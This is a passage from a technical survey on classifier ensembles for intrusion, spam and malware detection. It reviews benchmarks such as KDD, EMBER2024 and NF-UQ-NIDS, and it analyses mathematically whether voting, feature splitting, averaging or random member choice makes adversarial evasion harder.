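| Average cost per connection | 0.2331 | 0.2523 |
| Attacks flagged as an attack of any kind | 91.8% | 90.9% |
| Normal connections wrongly flagged | 0.55% | 0.45% |
| Remote-to-local attacks labelled correctly | 8.4% | 0.6% |
| User-to-root attacks labelled correctly | 13.2% | 3.5% |

The ensemble flagged slightly more attacks but also raised more false alarms, so these figures don't show which classifier would detect more at the same false-positive rate. About 84% of the ensemble's cost advantage came from remote-to-local attacks, where Pfahringer's two adjustments should have mattered most. A fair test of the ensemble itself would have compared it with a single tree that used the same sampling and cost rule.

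Only eight of the 24 entries beat the nearest-neighbour classifier, six of them by a statistically significant margin. The winner was not significantly better than the second- and third-placed entries. It labelled about 90% of the remote-to-local attacks as normal traffic, and these misses accounted for 80% of its total penalty for errors. These attacks made up 0.23% of the training data but 5.2% of the test data, and the organisers had warned contestants that the two sets differed.

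### Dividing the work among members

Giorgio Giacinto and Fabio Roli took a different approach in *Intrusion Detection in Computer Networks by Multiple Classifier Systems* (2002). Their design, shown in Roli's tutorial slides *Fusion of Multiple Pattern Classifiers* (2003), divides the features of a connection into three groups and trains separate classifiers on each. Intrinsic features, such as duration, describe the connection itself. Traffic features relate it to other recent connections, and content features, such as failed login attempts, describe what the sender transmitted. A fusion function then combines the classifiers' decisions.

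This division makes sense because different attacks leave traces in different places. A scan of a thousand machines is obvious from the traffic features, while a single guessed password may show up only in the content. According to Roli, the combination improved both the false-alarm rate and detection, particularly of unknown attacks. Giacinto and Roli (2003), in *Fusion of multiple classifiers for intrusion detection in computer networks*, then compared five ways of combining the decisions.

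In *Intrusion detection in computer networks by a modular ensemble of one-class classifiers*, Giacinto and Roli (2008) divided the traffic instead of the features. Each module models the traffic of one group of similar network services, with its own type of model and threshold. An engineer could therefore make the web module less sensitive without affecting the email module, or retrain one module when its services change. This flexibility is a good reason to build an ensemble even if a single large model would be equally accurate.

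Roli was enthusiastic about ensembles and thought combining classifiers could at least increase reliability where it did not improve performance. When someone at a 2002 summer school asked for an application in which combining surely would not help, nobody could clearly identify one. But Roli also saw a problem with the research. Designers who had once searched for the best classifier now had to search for the best combination rule, and Roli wondered whether the field had entered a vicious circle.

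The intrusion detector Kitsune also divides the features among its members, but mainly for speed. Mirsky, Doitshman and colleagues (2018) designed it to run on a cheap router and learn without labelled attacks. It uses autoencoders, neural networks that learn to reproduce their input after compressing it through a narrow middle layer. An autoencoder trained on normal traffic reproduces normal packets well and unusual ones badly, so its reconstruction error can serve as an anomaly score.

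Kitsune groups features that tend to vary together and gives each group to a small autoencoder. A final autoencoder takes the errors of these small autoencoders and learns how they normally relate. If two of the errors usually rise and fall together, the final autoencoder can give a high score when only one rises. The design resembles stacking but needs no labels.

The work an autoencoder does grows roughly with the square of its number of inputs. For 200 features, one large autoencoder needs about 200² = 40,000 units of work. Twenty small autoencoders with ten features each, plus a final one with 20 inputs, need about 20 × 10² + 20² = 2,400. The measured gain was smaller. On a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, throughput rose from about 1,000 packets a second with one autoencoder in the first layer to about 5,400 with 35.

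Mirsky and colleagues tested Kitsune on eight attacks on a network of surveillance cameras and one on a network of household devices. It outperformed two other detectors that learn from a stream of data, and did nearly as well as two that could go through stored data repeatedly. One of those two, the isolation forest, is itself an ensemble. Mirsky and colleagues advise users who care more about detection than speed to set the maximum group size close to either one feature or all of them. At both extremes Kitsune works like a single wide autoencoder, so following this advice means giving up most of the ensemble for better detection. However, groups of up to ten features sometimes detected more when the threshold allowed no false alarms.

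They also reported results at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, measured per packet. Each of their cameras sent between 195 and 350 packets a second, so the normal traffic from one camera would trigger a false alarm every three to five seconds.

### Faults in the intrusion data

The standard intrusion data sets make small differences between methods hard to interpret. Elkan points out that only 77,291 of the 311,029 test records in the KDD contest are distinct. Denial-of-service attacks make up 74% of the test records, and a classifier that recognises a few common floods will get most of those right. Two contestants, Ramesh Agarwal and Mahesh Joshi, also found errors in the test labels, which the organisers corrected before announcing the results.

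NSL-KDD, a 2009 revision, leaves out the duplicates but keeps the same simulated traffic from the 1990s. The newer CICIDS2017 data set contains five days of traffic from a test network, including staged attacks. Researchers who re-examined it found that the software for grouping packets into connections had split some connections incorrectly, and that some of the labels were wrong. The attacks also ran at set times from a handful of machines, so a classifier that learns an address or a port number can look very accurate on this data without learning much about attacks.

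Both a single tree and a forest can use shortcuts like these, which may be one reason why ensembles do not always outperform single models. *Application of bagging, boosting and stacking to intrusion detection* describes an experiment with naive Bayes (explained below), a decision tree, a rule learner and nearest neighbour, and with ensembles of them. Accuracy was above 99% on known intrusions but only about 60% on new ones, and none of the three ensemble methods improved it significantly. Stacking did reduce the false-positive rate by 47%, which matters a great deal when attacks are rare, but it was the slowest method and too slow for practical use in intrusion detection.

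This result weakens a common reason for using ensembles, that they cope better with new attacks. Roli reported an improvement on unknown attacks, but members trained on the same known attacks can easily miss the same new one.

### Boosting and stacking for spam

The early evidence from spam filtering is stronger. In *Boosting Trees for Anti-Spam Email Filtering* (2001), Carreras and Màrquez applied AdaBoost to PU1, a public collection of 481 spam and 618 legitimate messages. Each message had 26,449 features, one for each word in the collection. They noted that AdaBoost could handle them all, so nobody had to select the useful words beforehand.

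They compared boosting with a single decision tree and with published results for naive Bayes. A naive Bayes filter estimates how common each word is in spam and in legitimate mail, and combines these estimates as if words occurred independently. The table shows their percentages converted back into message counts.

| Filter | Spam caught, out of 481 | Legitimate messages flagged, out of 618 |
|---|---|---|
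| Naive Bayes | 404 | 21 |
| Single decision tree | 432 | 55 |
| Boosted single-word tests | 464 | 12 |
| Boosted deeper trees | 467 | 6 |

Boosting caught more spam and raised fewer false alarms, so a lower threshold cannot explain the improvement. The boosted filters were significantly more accurate than the single tree, but the differences among them were not significant. Deeper trees did, however, leave fewer messages for users to check. With the deepest boosted trees, users would have had to check the 23% of messages classified with the least confidence for the filter to make no mistakes on the rest, compared with 73% for boosted single-word tests.

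A single tree is a weak baseline, however. Carreras and Màrquez mention an earlier comparison by Harris Drucker and colleagues, in which support vector machines performed about as well as boosted trees. A support vector machine is a single model that looks for the boundary with the widest possible gap between the two classes. Drucker and colleagues suggested that support vector machines were slightly better at distinguishing the two kinds of mistake.

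In the same year, Sakkis, Androutsopoulos and colleagues combined a naive Bayes filter with a nearest-neighbour one in *Stacking classifiers for anti-spam filtering of e-mail*. They used 481 spam messages and 2,412 messages from a linguistics mailing list. The combining classifier, which they called the president of the committee, was another nearest-neighbour classifier. It received the two filters' scores and some of the words in the message.

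Stacking gave better results than either member. When both kinds of mistake counted equally, the naive Bayes filter made about 89 mistakes, the nearest-neighbour filter 67 and the stack 56. When blocking a legitimate message counted as nine mistakes, the totals were about 126, 132 and 118, a much smaller gain. Sakkis and colleagues tried 140 settings for the president and reported the best ones, which slightly overstates the stack's advantage. But they found that most of the other settings also beat both members, except when the president used only one or two neighbours.

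They chose these two members because their errors seemed "rather uncorrelated", but their own figures show considerable overlap. With both kinds of error weighted equally, the naive Bayes filter missed 17.6% of the spam and the nearest-neighbour filter 11.4%. If their errors had been independent, about 2% of the spam would have got past both filters, but 8.5% did. Even a president that always picked the right member would have missed that 8.5%. The actual president missed 10.4%, only one percentage point less than the nearest-neighbour filter alone.

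### Boosted trees as the malware benchmark

In malware detection, gradient-boosted trees became the usual baseline with EMBER, a public data set of features extracted from Windows programs. The security company Endgame released it in 2018 with a LightGBM model, and more than 600 publications have cited it. Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) report in *EMBER2024* that the LightGBM model for the 2018 edition had an AUC of 0.996. The AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a random malicious file a higher score than a random benign one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

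Trees suit this kind of data because the features are of different types. In the 2024 edition, each file has 2,568 features, including its size, counts of byte values, details of its digital signature and 88 indicators of errors and warnings that occur when software tries to read it. A tree tests one feature at a time against a cut-off, so it can use both a size in bytes and a yes-or-no value without having to compare them. A nearest-neighbour classifier would need a way to weigh a difference in file size against a missing signature.

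EMBER2024 covers 3.2 million files in six formats, collected between September 2023 and December 2024. Joyce and colleagues trained a LightGBM model with 500 rounds of boosting on the first 52 weeks of files and tested it on the last 12, so no test file was older than the training files. The model detected 94.5% of the malware at a false-positive rate of 1%. They give its AUC as 0.9949 in one place and 0.9969 in another, both close to the 2018 result.

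These numbers probably make malware detection look easier than it is. The labels come from VirusTotal, a service that scans files with about 70 antivirus products. Joyce and colleagues counted a file as malicious if at least five unrelated products flagged it and as benign if none did. They discarded the uncertain cases in between, which a real detector would also have to classify. In addition, half of the files in the ordinary test set are malicious, a far higher share than most users would encounter.

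Joyce and colleagues therefore also tested the model on two groups of harder malware. The first contains families absent from the training data. The second, their "challenge set", contains files that every antivirus product on VirusTotal missed at first but that enough of them flagged at least 30 days later. They combined each group with the same 303,000 benign files and measured the area under the precision-recall curve (PR AUC), roughly the average share of alarms that are real as the threshold varies.

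| Malware in the test | Number of malicious files | Share of all files tested | PR AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test set | 303,000 | 50% | 0.997 |
| New families | 2,709 | 0.9% | 0.899 |
| Challenge set | 6,315 | 2.0% | 0.572 |

A classifier that scored files at random would have a PR AUC about equal to the malicious share, so part of the drop from the first row to the second reflects the rarity of malware in the second test. Rarity does not explain the low score on the challenge set, because malware was more common there than in the test on new families. The ordinary AUC, which does not depend on how common malware is, fell to 0.954 on the challenge set. The model ranked a random challenge file below a random benign one 4.6% of the time, at least nine times as often as with ordinary malware.

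Joyce and colleagues released 14 classifiers with EMBER2024, all of them LightGBM models that they deliberately left untuned. The results therefore show that boosted trees are a good baseline for malware detection, but they do not show how closely a well-tuned single model could match that performance.

### Accuracy and resistance to attack

By 2008, researchers were also proposing ensembles as a defence. Corona, Giacinto and Roli (2008), in *Intrusion Detection in Computer Systems using Multiple Classifier Systems*, suggested that ensembles may make an intrusion detection system more robust against attacks on the system itself. This is plausible, but the benchmark results cannot confirm it, because nobody had altered the test inputs to fool the classifier being tested. Even the files in the challenge set, which had got past antivirus products, were not designed to fool the LightGBM model.

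Suppose two spam filters each take a majority vote of three members. All three members of the first filter look for the word "pills". In the second, one looks for "pills", one for "cheap" and one for "order". If every spam message in the test data contains all three words and no legitimate message contains any of them, both filters are 100% accurate. A spammer who writes "p1lls" instead of "pills" gets past the first filter, but the second still classifies the message as spam by two votes to one. The test could not distinguish the filters because no message in it contained only some of the three words. A larger test set from the same source would help only if it contained messages like the ones attackers will write.

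Members that make different mistakes on ordinary inputs can still be affected by the same edit. For their spam filter, Sakkis and colleagues ranked words by how much information each one gives about whether a message is spam. When they weighted both kinds of error equally, the naive Bayes member used the top 100 words, the nearest-neighbour member the top 600 and the best president the top 300. The other two classifiers therefore used every word that the naive Bayes member used, and a spammer who misspelled one of those words would change the input to all three.

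Members can share this weakness even when they have no features in common. Kitsune gives each of its small autoencoders different features, but it computes all the features from the same packets. An attacker who sends packets more slowly may therefore change the inputs to many of the autoencoders at once.

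## Mathematical arguments on whether combining classifiers makes evasion harder

The usual argument for ensembles as a defence is that an attacker has to fool several classifiers instead of one. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2010), in *Multiple classifier systems for robust classifier design in adversarial environments*, called this claim questionable because nobody had examined it in depth. They also cited evidence against it from systems that identify people by several traits, such as face and fingerprint, which an impostor could fool by faking just one. Whether the claim holds depends on how the ensemble combines its members, how far their weaknesses overlap and what the attacker knows.

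### Fooling a vote

Suppose a manipulation fools each of an ensemble's three members independently with probability p. The OR rule flags an input if at least one member flags it, so the attacker has to fool all three, which happens with probability p³. The attacker beats the majority rule by fooling at least two members, which has probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³. The AND rule flags an input only if all three members flag it, so the attacker needs to fool just one, which has probability 1 − (1 − p)³.

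| | One member | OR rule | Majority rule | AND rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate, p = 0.2 | 20% | 0.8% | 10.4% | 48.8% |
| Attack success rate, p = 0.5 | 50% | 12.5% | 50% | 87.5% |
| Attack success rate, p = 0.8 | 80% | 51.2% | 89.6% | 99.2% |
| False positives, 1% per member | 1% | 2.97% | 0.03% | 0.0001% |

Majority voting makes evasion harder if the attack fools each member less than half the time, and easier if it fools each member more often than that. Adding members strengthens both effects. An attack that fools each of 25 members 80% of the time would fool the majority more than 99.9% of the time.

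The OR rule looks best in every row except the last, where it flags almost three times as many benign inputs as one member does. A fair comparison would set the members' thresholds so that every rule had the same false-positive rate. If that rate is 1%, each member can flag only 0.33% of benign inputs under the OR rule, but 5.9% under the majority rule and 21.5% under the AND rule.

How much this matters depends on the scores. Suppose each member's scores are normally distributed for both benign inputs and manipulated malicious inputs, with different means but the same standard deviation, and a single member with a 1% false-positive rate misses half of the manipulated inputs. The results are as follows.

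| Rule, with 1% false positives in total | Chance of fooling each member | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One member | 50% | 50% |
| OR rule | 65% | 27% |
| Majority rule | 22% | 13% |
| AND rule | 6% | 17% |

The OR rule drops from first to last among the three voting rules because its members need such high thresholds. All three rules still do better than a single member, but they use three independent sources of evidence where the single member uses one. A single classifier that added the three scores would let only 4% of the attacks through, because it would keep the information about confidence that voting discards.

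### Shared weaknesses and repeated attempts

These figures all depend on the assumption that the members' weaknesses are independent. Suppose instead that a share c of manipulations fools all three members, and that the rest fool each member independently, with the probability that keeps p at 0.5 overall.

| Rule | c = 0 | c = 20% | c = 40% | c = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR rule | 12.5% | 24.2% | 40.3% | 50% |
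| Majority rule | 50% | 45.3% | 44.4% | 50% |
| AND rule | 87.5% | 80.5% | 65.3% | 50% |

If one manipulation in five exploits a shared weakness (c = 0.2), the attack success rate against the OR rule nearly doubles, and adding more members of the same kind can never bring it below c. Overlap also raises the false alarm rate. If half of each member's false alarms are common to all three, the majority rule flags about 0.5% of benign inputs instead of 0.03%.

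An attacker who can try again also gains a lot. If a manipulation beats the OR rule 12.5% of the time, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has a 74% probability of getting through at least once. An attacker who knows all the members can do better than trying manipulations at random, by searching for one that fools every member. Success then depends on whether such a manipulation exists among the changes the attacker can make, and p gives little information about that.

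### Giving members different features

One way to reduce overlap is to give the members different information. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2009) analysed two versions of this idea in *Evade Hard Multiple Classifier Systems*.

In the first, an engineer adds members with new features to a filter that sums its members' scores. The spammer modifies a message only if its delivery is worth more than the modification costs, and lowering the score by one point costs one unit. Suppose the threshold is 5, a spam message scores 6.5 and its delivery is worth 4 units. Lowering the score to the threshold costs 1.5 units, so the spammer does it. If the new members add 3 points to the message's score, the cost rises to 4.5 units and the spammer gives up.

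Adding members to the ensemble makes evasion harder only if they add little to the scores of legitimate mail. Otherwise, the engineer would also have to raise the threshold. The benefit also comes from the new features, which a single retrained model could use too.

The second version divides the same features among several members and combines their decisions with the OR rule. The attacker then has to evade every member that flags the message. Biggio and colleagues measured the difficulty of evasion by the average number of features the attacker has to change. When they simulated an attacker who could switch off one SpamAssassin feature per message, a single classifier missed about 70% of the spam, while the split ensembles missed between 35% and 45%. On unmodified mail, however, the single classifier caught more spam and had fewer false positives.

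A small example shows why the difference in false positives matters. Suppose six features each add 1 to a message's score, and a filter flags messages that score 5 or more. A spammer whose message has all six features needs to remove two. If an engineer instead splits the features evenly between two filters that each flag a score of 2 or more, the spammer has to remove two features from each half to evade both, or four in total.

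But in this example, lowering the single filter's threshold to 3 is a better defence than splitting the features. It would also force the spammer to remove four features, and it would raise fewer false alarms. The split pair flags every message that this filter flags, because any message with three or more of the six features has at least two in the same half. The pair also flags messages with only two features if both are in the same half.

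Splitting the features among classifiers is more useful when one feature would otherwise dominate. If the word "pills" is by far the best sign of spam, a single filter may depend on it almost entirely, but removing it affects only one member of a split ensemble.

### Spreading the weight over more features

A filter can also become less dependent on its best features without voting. Kolcz and Teo suggested in 2009 that a weighted-sum filter is harder to evade if its weights are as even as possible. Suppose a message has four features and the filter flags a score of 4 or more. With weights of 5, 1, 1 and 1, the message scores 8, and removing the first feature lowers its score to 3. With weights of 2, 2, 2 and 2, it also scores 8, but the spammer must remove three features to bring the score below 4.

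No other weights with the same total would do better here than equal ones. A spammer who removes m of k features will remove the m with the largest weights, and these weights always add up to at least m/k of the total. With equal weights, the loss is exactly m/k of the total.

Even weights can make a filter miss spam, because some features are better evidence than others. A message that contains only the first feature scores 5 with the uneven weights and 2 with the even ones, so the filter with even weights misses it. Kolcz and Teo therefore expected a trade-off between robustness and accuracy on unmodified mail.

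The argument also assumes that the attacker can change only a limited number of features. This suits a word list but not every kind of data. If an attacker can lower all four features by half at once, the score falls by 4 with either set of weights, so spreading the weights evenly makes no difference.

In 2010, Biggio and colleagues proposed that bagging and random subspaces produce more even weights as a side effect. With random subspaces, some members are trained without the strongest feature and use only the others. For example, suppose a filter uses four words and each member is trained on two of them, chosen at random. "Pills" gets a weight of 5 in every member that uses it, while the other words get a weight of 1 in members that use "pills" and 3 in members that don't. Averaged over all members, counting unused words as 0, "pills" has a weight of 2.5 and each other word has a weight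 of about 1.17. "Pills" therefore makes up 42% of the total weight, compared with 63% in a single filter with weights of 5, 1, 1 and 1.

The reasoning is weaker for bagging. Each bootstrap sample leaves out some training messages, so the strongest feature may look less decisive in some samples than in the full data, but every member is still trained on it. Biggio and colleagues thought bagging was less likely than random subspaces to even out the weights when a few features are much stronger than the rest. They offered no proof for either method, because the effect on the weights was hard to analyse. In their spam experiments, more even weights usually, but not always, accompanied better resistance to attack.

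The average of several weighted-sum filters is itself a weighted-sum filter. Once averaged, the ensemble takes no more computation to run than a single filter, but an attacker also has only one filter to evade. Any gain in robustness comes from that filter's weights, and an engineer could try to make the weights more even directly when training or tuning a single filter.

### Averaging differentiable models

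The same objection applies to neural networks. A network is differentiable, so an attacker who knows it can calculate its gradient, which lists how fast the score changes with each feature. The average of several differentiable models is also differentiable, and its gradient is the average of their gradients. The attacker can therefore search for a manipulation as if the ensemble were a single large model, although each step takes about ten times as much computation with ten members.

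An attacker can evade an ensemble that averages its members' scores without fooling every member. Suppose three detectors give a file scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, and the ensemble flags any file whose average is 0.5 or more. If a manipulation lowers the second and third scores to 0.2, the average falls to 0.43 and the file gets through, even though the first detector still gives it 0.9.

A single search can still be a hard one, so the objection does not prove that averaging is useless. Suppose M members give an input the same score and have gradients of the same length, and let c be the cosine similarity of any two gradients. This measure is 1 if the gradients point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The length of the average gradient, as a multiple of one member's, is

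√(c + (1 − c)/M).

If the gradient is shorter, the attacker has to make a larger change for the same effect. If the gradients stay constant over the whole change, as they do for weighted sums, the required change is larger by the following factors.

| Cosine similarity c | 3 members | 10 members | Unlimited members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.73 | 3.16 | No limit |
| 0.3 | 1.37 | 1.64 | 1.83 |
| 0.9 | 1.04 | 1.05 | 1.05 |

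The expression under the root is the same as in the formula for the variance of an average, with c in place of the correlation ρ. Here too, once there are a few members, making them less similar helps more than adding others.

A larger single model is also an alternative to averaging. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, examined MRBoost, a boosted ensemble of neural networks that resists attacks better than one adversarially trained network of the same design but needs about four times the computation. They found that larger single networks with adversarial training matched MRBoost in both robustness and computation.

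### Members with different gradients

If similar gradients are the problem, an engineer could train members to have different ones. Yang and colleagues (2021) worked out in *TRS* that this limits transfer attacks only if the models are also smooth. A model is smooth if its gradient changes slowly as the input changes. Formally, the gradients at any two inputs may differ by at most β times the distance between the inputs, so a smaller β means a smoother model.

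For an attack that tries to get a particular wrong label, such as "benign" for a malicious file, they proved that

chance of transfer ≤ (ξ₁ + ξ₂) / (ℓ − εB(1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − βε²).

Here ξ₁ and ξ₂ are the two models' average losses on ordinary data. ℓ is the smallest loss that either model assigns to the attacker's chosen label before any manipulation. ε is the largest change allowed, and B is the maximum gradient length. S is the highest cosine similarity between the two models' gradients at any input. The bound applies only when the denominator is positive.

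The term with S arises because a change that closely follows one model's gradient cannot also closely follow another that points in a different direction, so it must be inefficient against at least one of the models. The last term, βε², accounts for the gradients changing direction as the input changes.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that ξ₁ + ξ₂ = 0.1, ℓ = 4 and εB = 1.5. The bound on the chance of transfer is then:

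| | Gradients in the same direction (S = 1) | Gradients at right angles (S = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth models (βε² = 0.1) | 11% | 7% |
| Less smooth models (βε² = 0.9) | 100% | 19% |

If βε² is above 1.44, there is no guarantee even for gradients at right angles. Yang and colleagues also proved a lower bound showing that an attack that works well on one smooth model must often transfer to another accurate model with similar gradients.

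Smoothness matters because a gradient describes a model's behaviour only very close to a given input. Without it, two models' boundaries can zigzag at right angles to each other almost everywhere yet stay very close together, so a change that crosses one usually crosses the other.

Yang and colleagues' experiments on images fit this explanation. They trained one ensemble only so that its models' gradients differed and another so that its models were also smooth, then attacked each with full knowledge of the models. On handwritten digits, the first ensemble classified none of the manipulated images correctly and the second classified 93.0% correctly. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the first again classified none correctly and the second 50.5%, which fell to 15.1% when the attacker could make changes twice as large.

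The theorem is more useful as a guide for training than as a guarantee for a deployed detector. ℓ is a worst case over all inputs, so one malicious file that either model already almost accepts as benign can make the denominator negative. Part of the benefit does not come from combining models, since a model with small, slowly changing gradients is harder to attack even on its own. A limit on transfer between two models also does not establish how well their average resists an attacker who targets it directly.

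### Choosing a member at random

An ensemble can also classify each input with a single member, chosen at random each time. The attacker may know all the members but can't know which one the ensemble will use. This also saves computation, because only one member has to run.

In *Adversarial Pattern Classification Using Multiple Classifiers and Randomisation*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2008) supported this idea with the cost-benefit model described above. In their example, getting a message through is worth 5 to the attacker. A small modification costs 3 and evades only the first of two classifiers, while a larger one costs 6 and evades both.

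An attacker who knows that the first classifier is in use makes the small modification and gains 2. If the defender instead chooses between the classifiers by coin toss, the small modification has an expected value of 0.5 × 5 − 3 = −0.5 and the large one has a value of 5 − 6 = −1, so the attacker does better by leaving the message unchanged. The defender then catches the unmodified message even when the coin picks the weaker classifier.

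The result depends on modifications greatly reducing the attacker's payoff. If a delivered message were worth 7, the large modification would have a payoff of 1 and the small one 0.5, so the attacker would choose the large one and get through every time.

Biggio and colleagues then simulated the defence with SpamAssassin. They learned 100 sets of weights from different random samples of email and assumed that the filter used one at random. Without an attack, the filter missed 0.97% of spam on average. It missed 19.55% if the attacker knew which set was in use, and 11.21% if the attacker knew all 100 sets but not which one was in use. Hiding the choice therefore prevented about 43% of the misses. They did not test a filter that used the average of the 100 sets, so the experiment can't show whether choosing at random is better than averaging. They also warned that too much randomness may lead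 the filter to use poor classifiers.

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) made a more general case for randomly mixing classifiers in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*. In their model, the attacker incurs a small penalty for every change, and so moves only inputs near the boundary between the classes, and no further than necessary. The defender can respond by relabelling the narrow zone where these inputs end up, but then the attacker has a new best move. Pinot and colleagues proved that this cycle never ends, so no fixed classifier is best against every attack. They also proved that for any fixed classifier, some random mixture does better in the worst case.

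To build such a mixture, they used adversarial training for one network and trained a second on images manipulated to fool the first. On CIFAR-10, they reported 55% accuracy under attack, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone.

*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) showed that the test behind this result was too weak. The attack followed the gradient of the two networks' average loss, so in effect it targeted an averaged model that the defender never uses. Suppose an attacker can make a change of length 1, and fooling the first network takes a change of 0.9 in one feature while fooling the second takes 0.9 in another. An attack on the average changes both features by 0.71 and fools neither network. The ensemble seems perfectly robust, although an attacker who put the whole change into one feature would fool it half the time.

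Their own attack takes each member in turn, computes a change that should fool it, adds that change to those made so far and keeps the result only if the ensemble's expected accuracy does not rise. They proved that, for members that are weighted sums, this attack succeeds whenever all the members classify the input correctly and a successful change exists.

On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-20, a small network design, the random ensemble had 61.1% accuracy under the older attack and 40.7% under the new one. Its first member, a single network with adversarial training, had 45.7%, so the ensemble did worse than that network alone. The same happened with four other network designs and on three other image datasets.

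They also tested three networks that other researchers had trained to have different weaknesses. Each was about 87% accurate on manipulated images aimed at one of the others, but 0% accurate on images aimed at itself. If an attacker could only aim at one network at a time, choosing among the three at random would give about 58% accuracy. The new attack reduced accuracy to 14.9%, so it must have found many changes that fooled more than one network. Attacks on one member may therefore rarely transfer to another even when changes that fool both are easy to find.

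These results broke a particular defence without refuting the theory that random mixtures can help. In their 2023 paper, Dbouk and Shanbhag gave the exact condition for two members. Let η₁ and η₂ be the shares of inputs on which the attacker can fool each member, and let R be the share on which the attacker can fool either one but no single change fools both. Random choice beats the better member if and only if R is larger than the difference between η₁ and η₂. The best mixture is then always half and half, and it fails on a share

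½(η₁ + η₂ − R).

Suppose that out of 100 malicious files, the attacker can fool only the first detector on 10, only the second on another 10, and both with the same change on 20. On a further 20, the attacker can fool either detector but needs a different change for each. Each detector alone lets through 50 files. Choosing between them by coin toss lets through 40 on average, because R, the share of files that need a different change for each detector, is 20%, and the formula gives ½(50% + 50% − 20%). The OR rule would let through only the 20 files on which one change fools both detectors, but it would raise more false alarms. Random choice avoids this increase because its false-positive rate is the average of the two detectors' rates.

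They also proved a limit on what random choice can achieve. With two members, the attack success rate is at least half the rate against the worse member alone or the full rate against the better member alone, whichever is lower. In the defence of Pinot and colleagues, the attacker could fool the second network on every image. Half of that is 50%, which was lower than the success rate against the first network, so the mixture's accuracy under attack could not exceed 50%. The reported 55% and the 61.1% measured with the older attack were therefore both too high.

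In security, choosing a member at random for each input has a further weakness, because the attacker can often send the same thing again. A change that fools only one of two equally likely members gets through half the time, which may be enough for a spammer who sends a million copies. If the attacker sends five copies, the chance that at least one gets through is 97%.

Dbouk and Shanbhag then designed a better way to train random ensembles, which uses boosting and accounts for their stronger attack. The resulting ensembles were about as robust as single adversarially trained networks and averaged ensembles, but needed only a fraction of the computation.

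## Intrusion detection tests with adversarial traffic made in advance

The most common test of an ensemble in intrusion detection is a transfer attack. The experimenter uses a substitute model, usually a neural network, to make one batch of manipulated traffic records, then replays the batch against other models, including an ensemble. The same batch can test any number of models, even decision trees, which have no gradient for an attack to follow. However, the experimenter designs the records to fool the substitute model rather than the ensemble.

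The simplest way to make such records is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It calculates how the network's loss on the correct label, "malicious", changes with each feature, and moves every feature by the same small amount ε in the direction that increases the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss at x).

Suppose a record has three features with values 0.20, 0.70 and 0.50. The loss rises with the first and third and falls with the second. With ε = 0.05, FGSM changes the values to 0.25, 0.65 and 0.55. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps, recalculates the gradient after each, and keeps the total change within a fixed limit.

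### Early experiments with voting

Debicha, Debatty and colleagues (2021), in *Detect & Reject for Transferability of Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, split training data from NSL-KDD into two halves. They trained a neural network on one half and five target models on the other: a support vector machine, a decision tree, a random forest, logistic regression and linear discriminant analysis, which also separates the classes by a weighted sum. They made adversarial records on the neural network with FGSM and PGD, so the attack used neither the targets nor their training data. These records lowered the accuracy of all five targets. A majority vote of the five also failed to resist the attack, and Debicha and colleagues concluded that ensembles cannot improve robustness. Alatawi (2026), in *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, mistakenly cites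 their experiment as evidence that ensembles help.

The decision tree and the random forest lost the least accuracy. Debicha and colleagues suggest this is because neither is differentiable. A tree's output changes only when a feature crosses one of its cut-offs, so a small step along a network's gradient may change nothing. But the other three models could outvote the two tree-based ones whenever the attack fooled all three.

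Retraining worked better than voting. Debicha and colleagues added PGD records to the training data under a third label, "adversarial", so that each model could reject manipulated traffic. All five models improved, and the two tree-based models recognised more of the manipulated records than the other three.

In *Adversarial Machine Learning in Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Alhajjar, Maxwell and Bastian (2020) found that ensembles resisted adversarial records better on average than other models. They tested 11 models on NSL-KDD with records from several sources, including a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mutates and recombines the most successful records, and a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces records and another tries to recognise them. The GAN was more successful against ensembles than the other methods were, and Alhajjar and colleagues attribute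 its strength partly to a voting classifier they used to train it.

In their tests, a single decision tree was extremely vulnerable, but in Debicha and colleagues' it was among the most robust models. The kind of attack probably explains the difference, since a genetic algorithm doesn't need a gradient and can find a tree's cut-offs by chance. A tree that withstands adversarial records made using a neural network may therefore have no general resistance to evasion.

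In an earlier master's thesis, *Adversarial Deep Learning Against Intrusion Detection Classifiers*, Rigaki (2017) lowered the accuracy of several detectors by between 5% and 28% without using any knowledge of them. According to Alatawi, the voting ensembles in the thesis did not necessarily do better than individual models.

### A comparison of fifteen models

Alatawi ran a much larger test on NF-UQ-NIDS, a collection that merges several intrusion data sets into one format. Its records are NetFlow summaries, which describe a connection by properties such as its duration and number of bytes. Alatawi used 6.3 million records, of which 82% were normal and the rest came from twenty types of attack.

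The substitute was a neural network with two hidden layers. Alatawi ran eight evasion methods against it, including FGSM, PGD and DeepFool, which estimates the smallest change that will move an input across the network's decision boundary. Alatawi then replayed the resulting adversarial examples against 14 other models. Those made with PGD, FGSM and DeepFool transferred especially well, with median success rates between 82% and 88% across the models.

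Alatawi reports how much malicious traffic each model detected before and after the manipulated records were added to the test set. The attack success rates in the table are calculated from those figures and the number of records of each kind. The false-positive rates are calculated from the balanced accuracy, which is the average of the detection rate and the share of benign records that a model labels correctly. All percentages are approximate.

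| Model | Unmodified attacks missed | Attack success rate | Benign records flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute network | 8% | 82% | 2% |
| Another neural network | 9% | 32% | 1% |
| Single decision tree | 3% | 63% | 1% |
| Random forest | 3% | 71% | 1% |
| XGBoost | 3% | 52% | 1% |
| LightGBM | 2% | 25% | 6% |

LightGBM looks the most robust, but it also flagged several times as many benign records as the other models did, so some of its advantage may come from flagging records more readily in general. The second neural network missed only 32% of the manipulated records with a false-positive rate of about 1%, even though it was the same general kind of model as the substitute.

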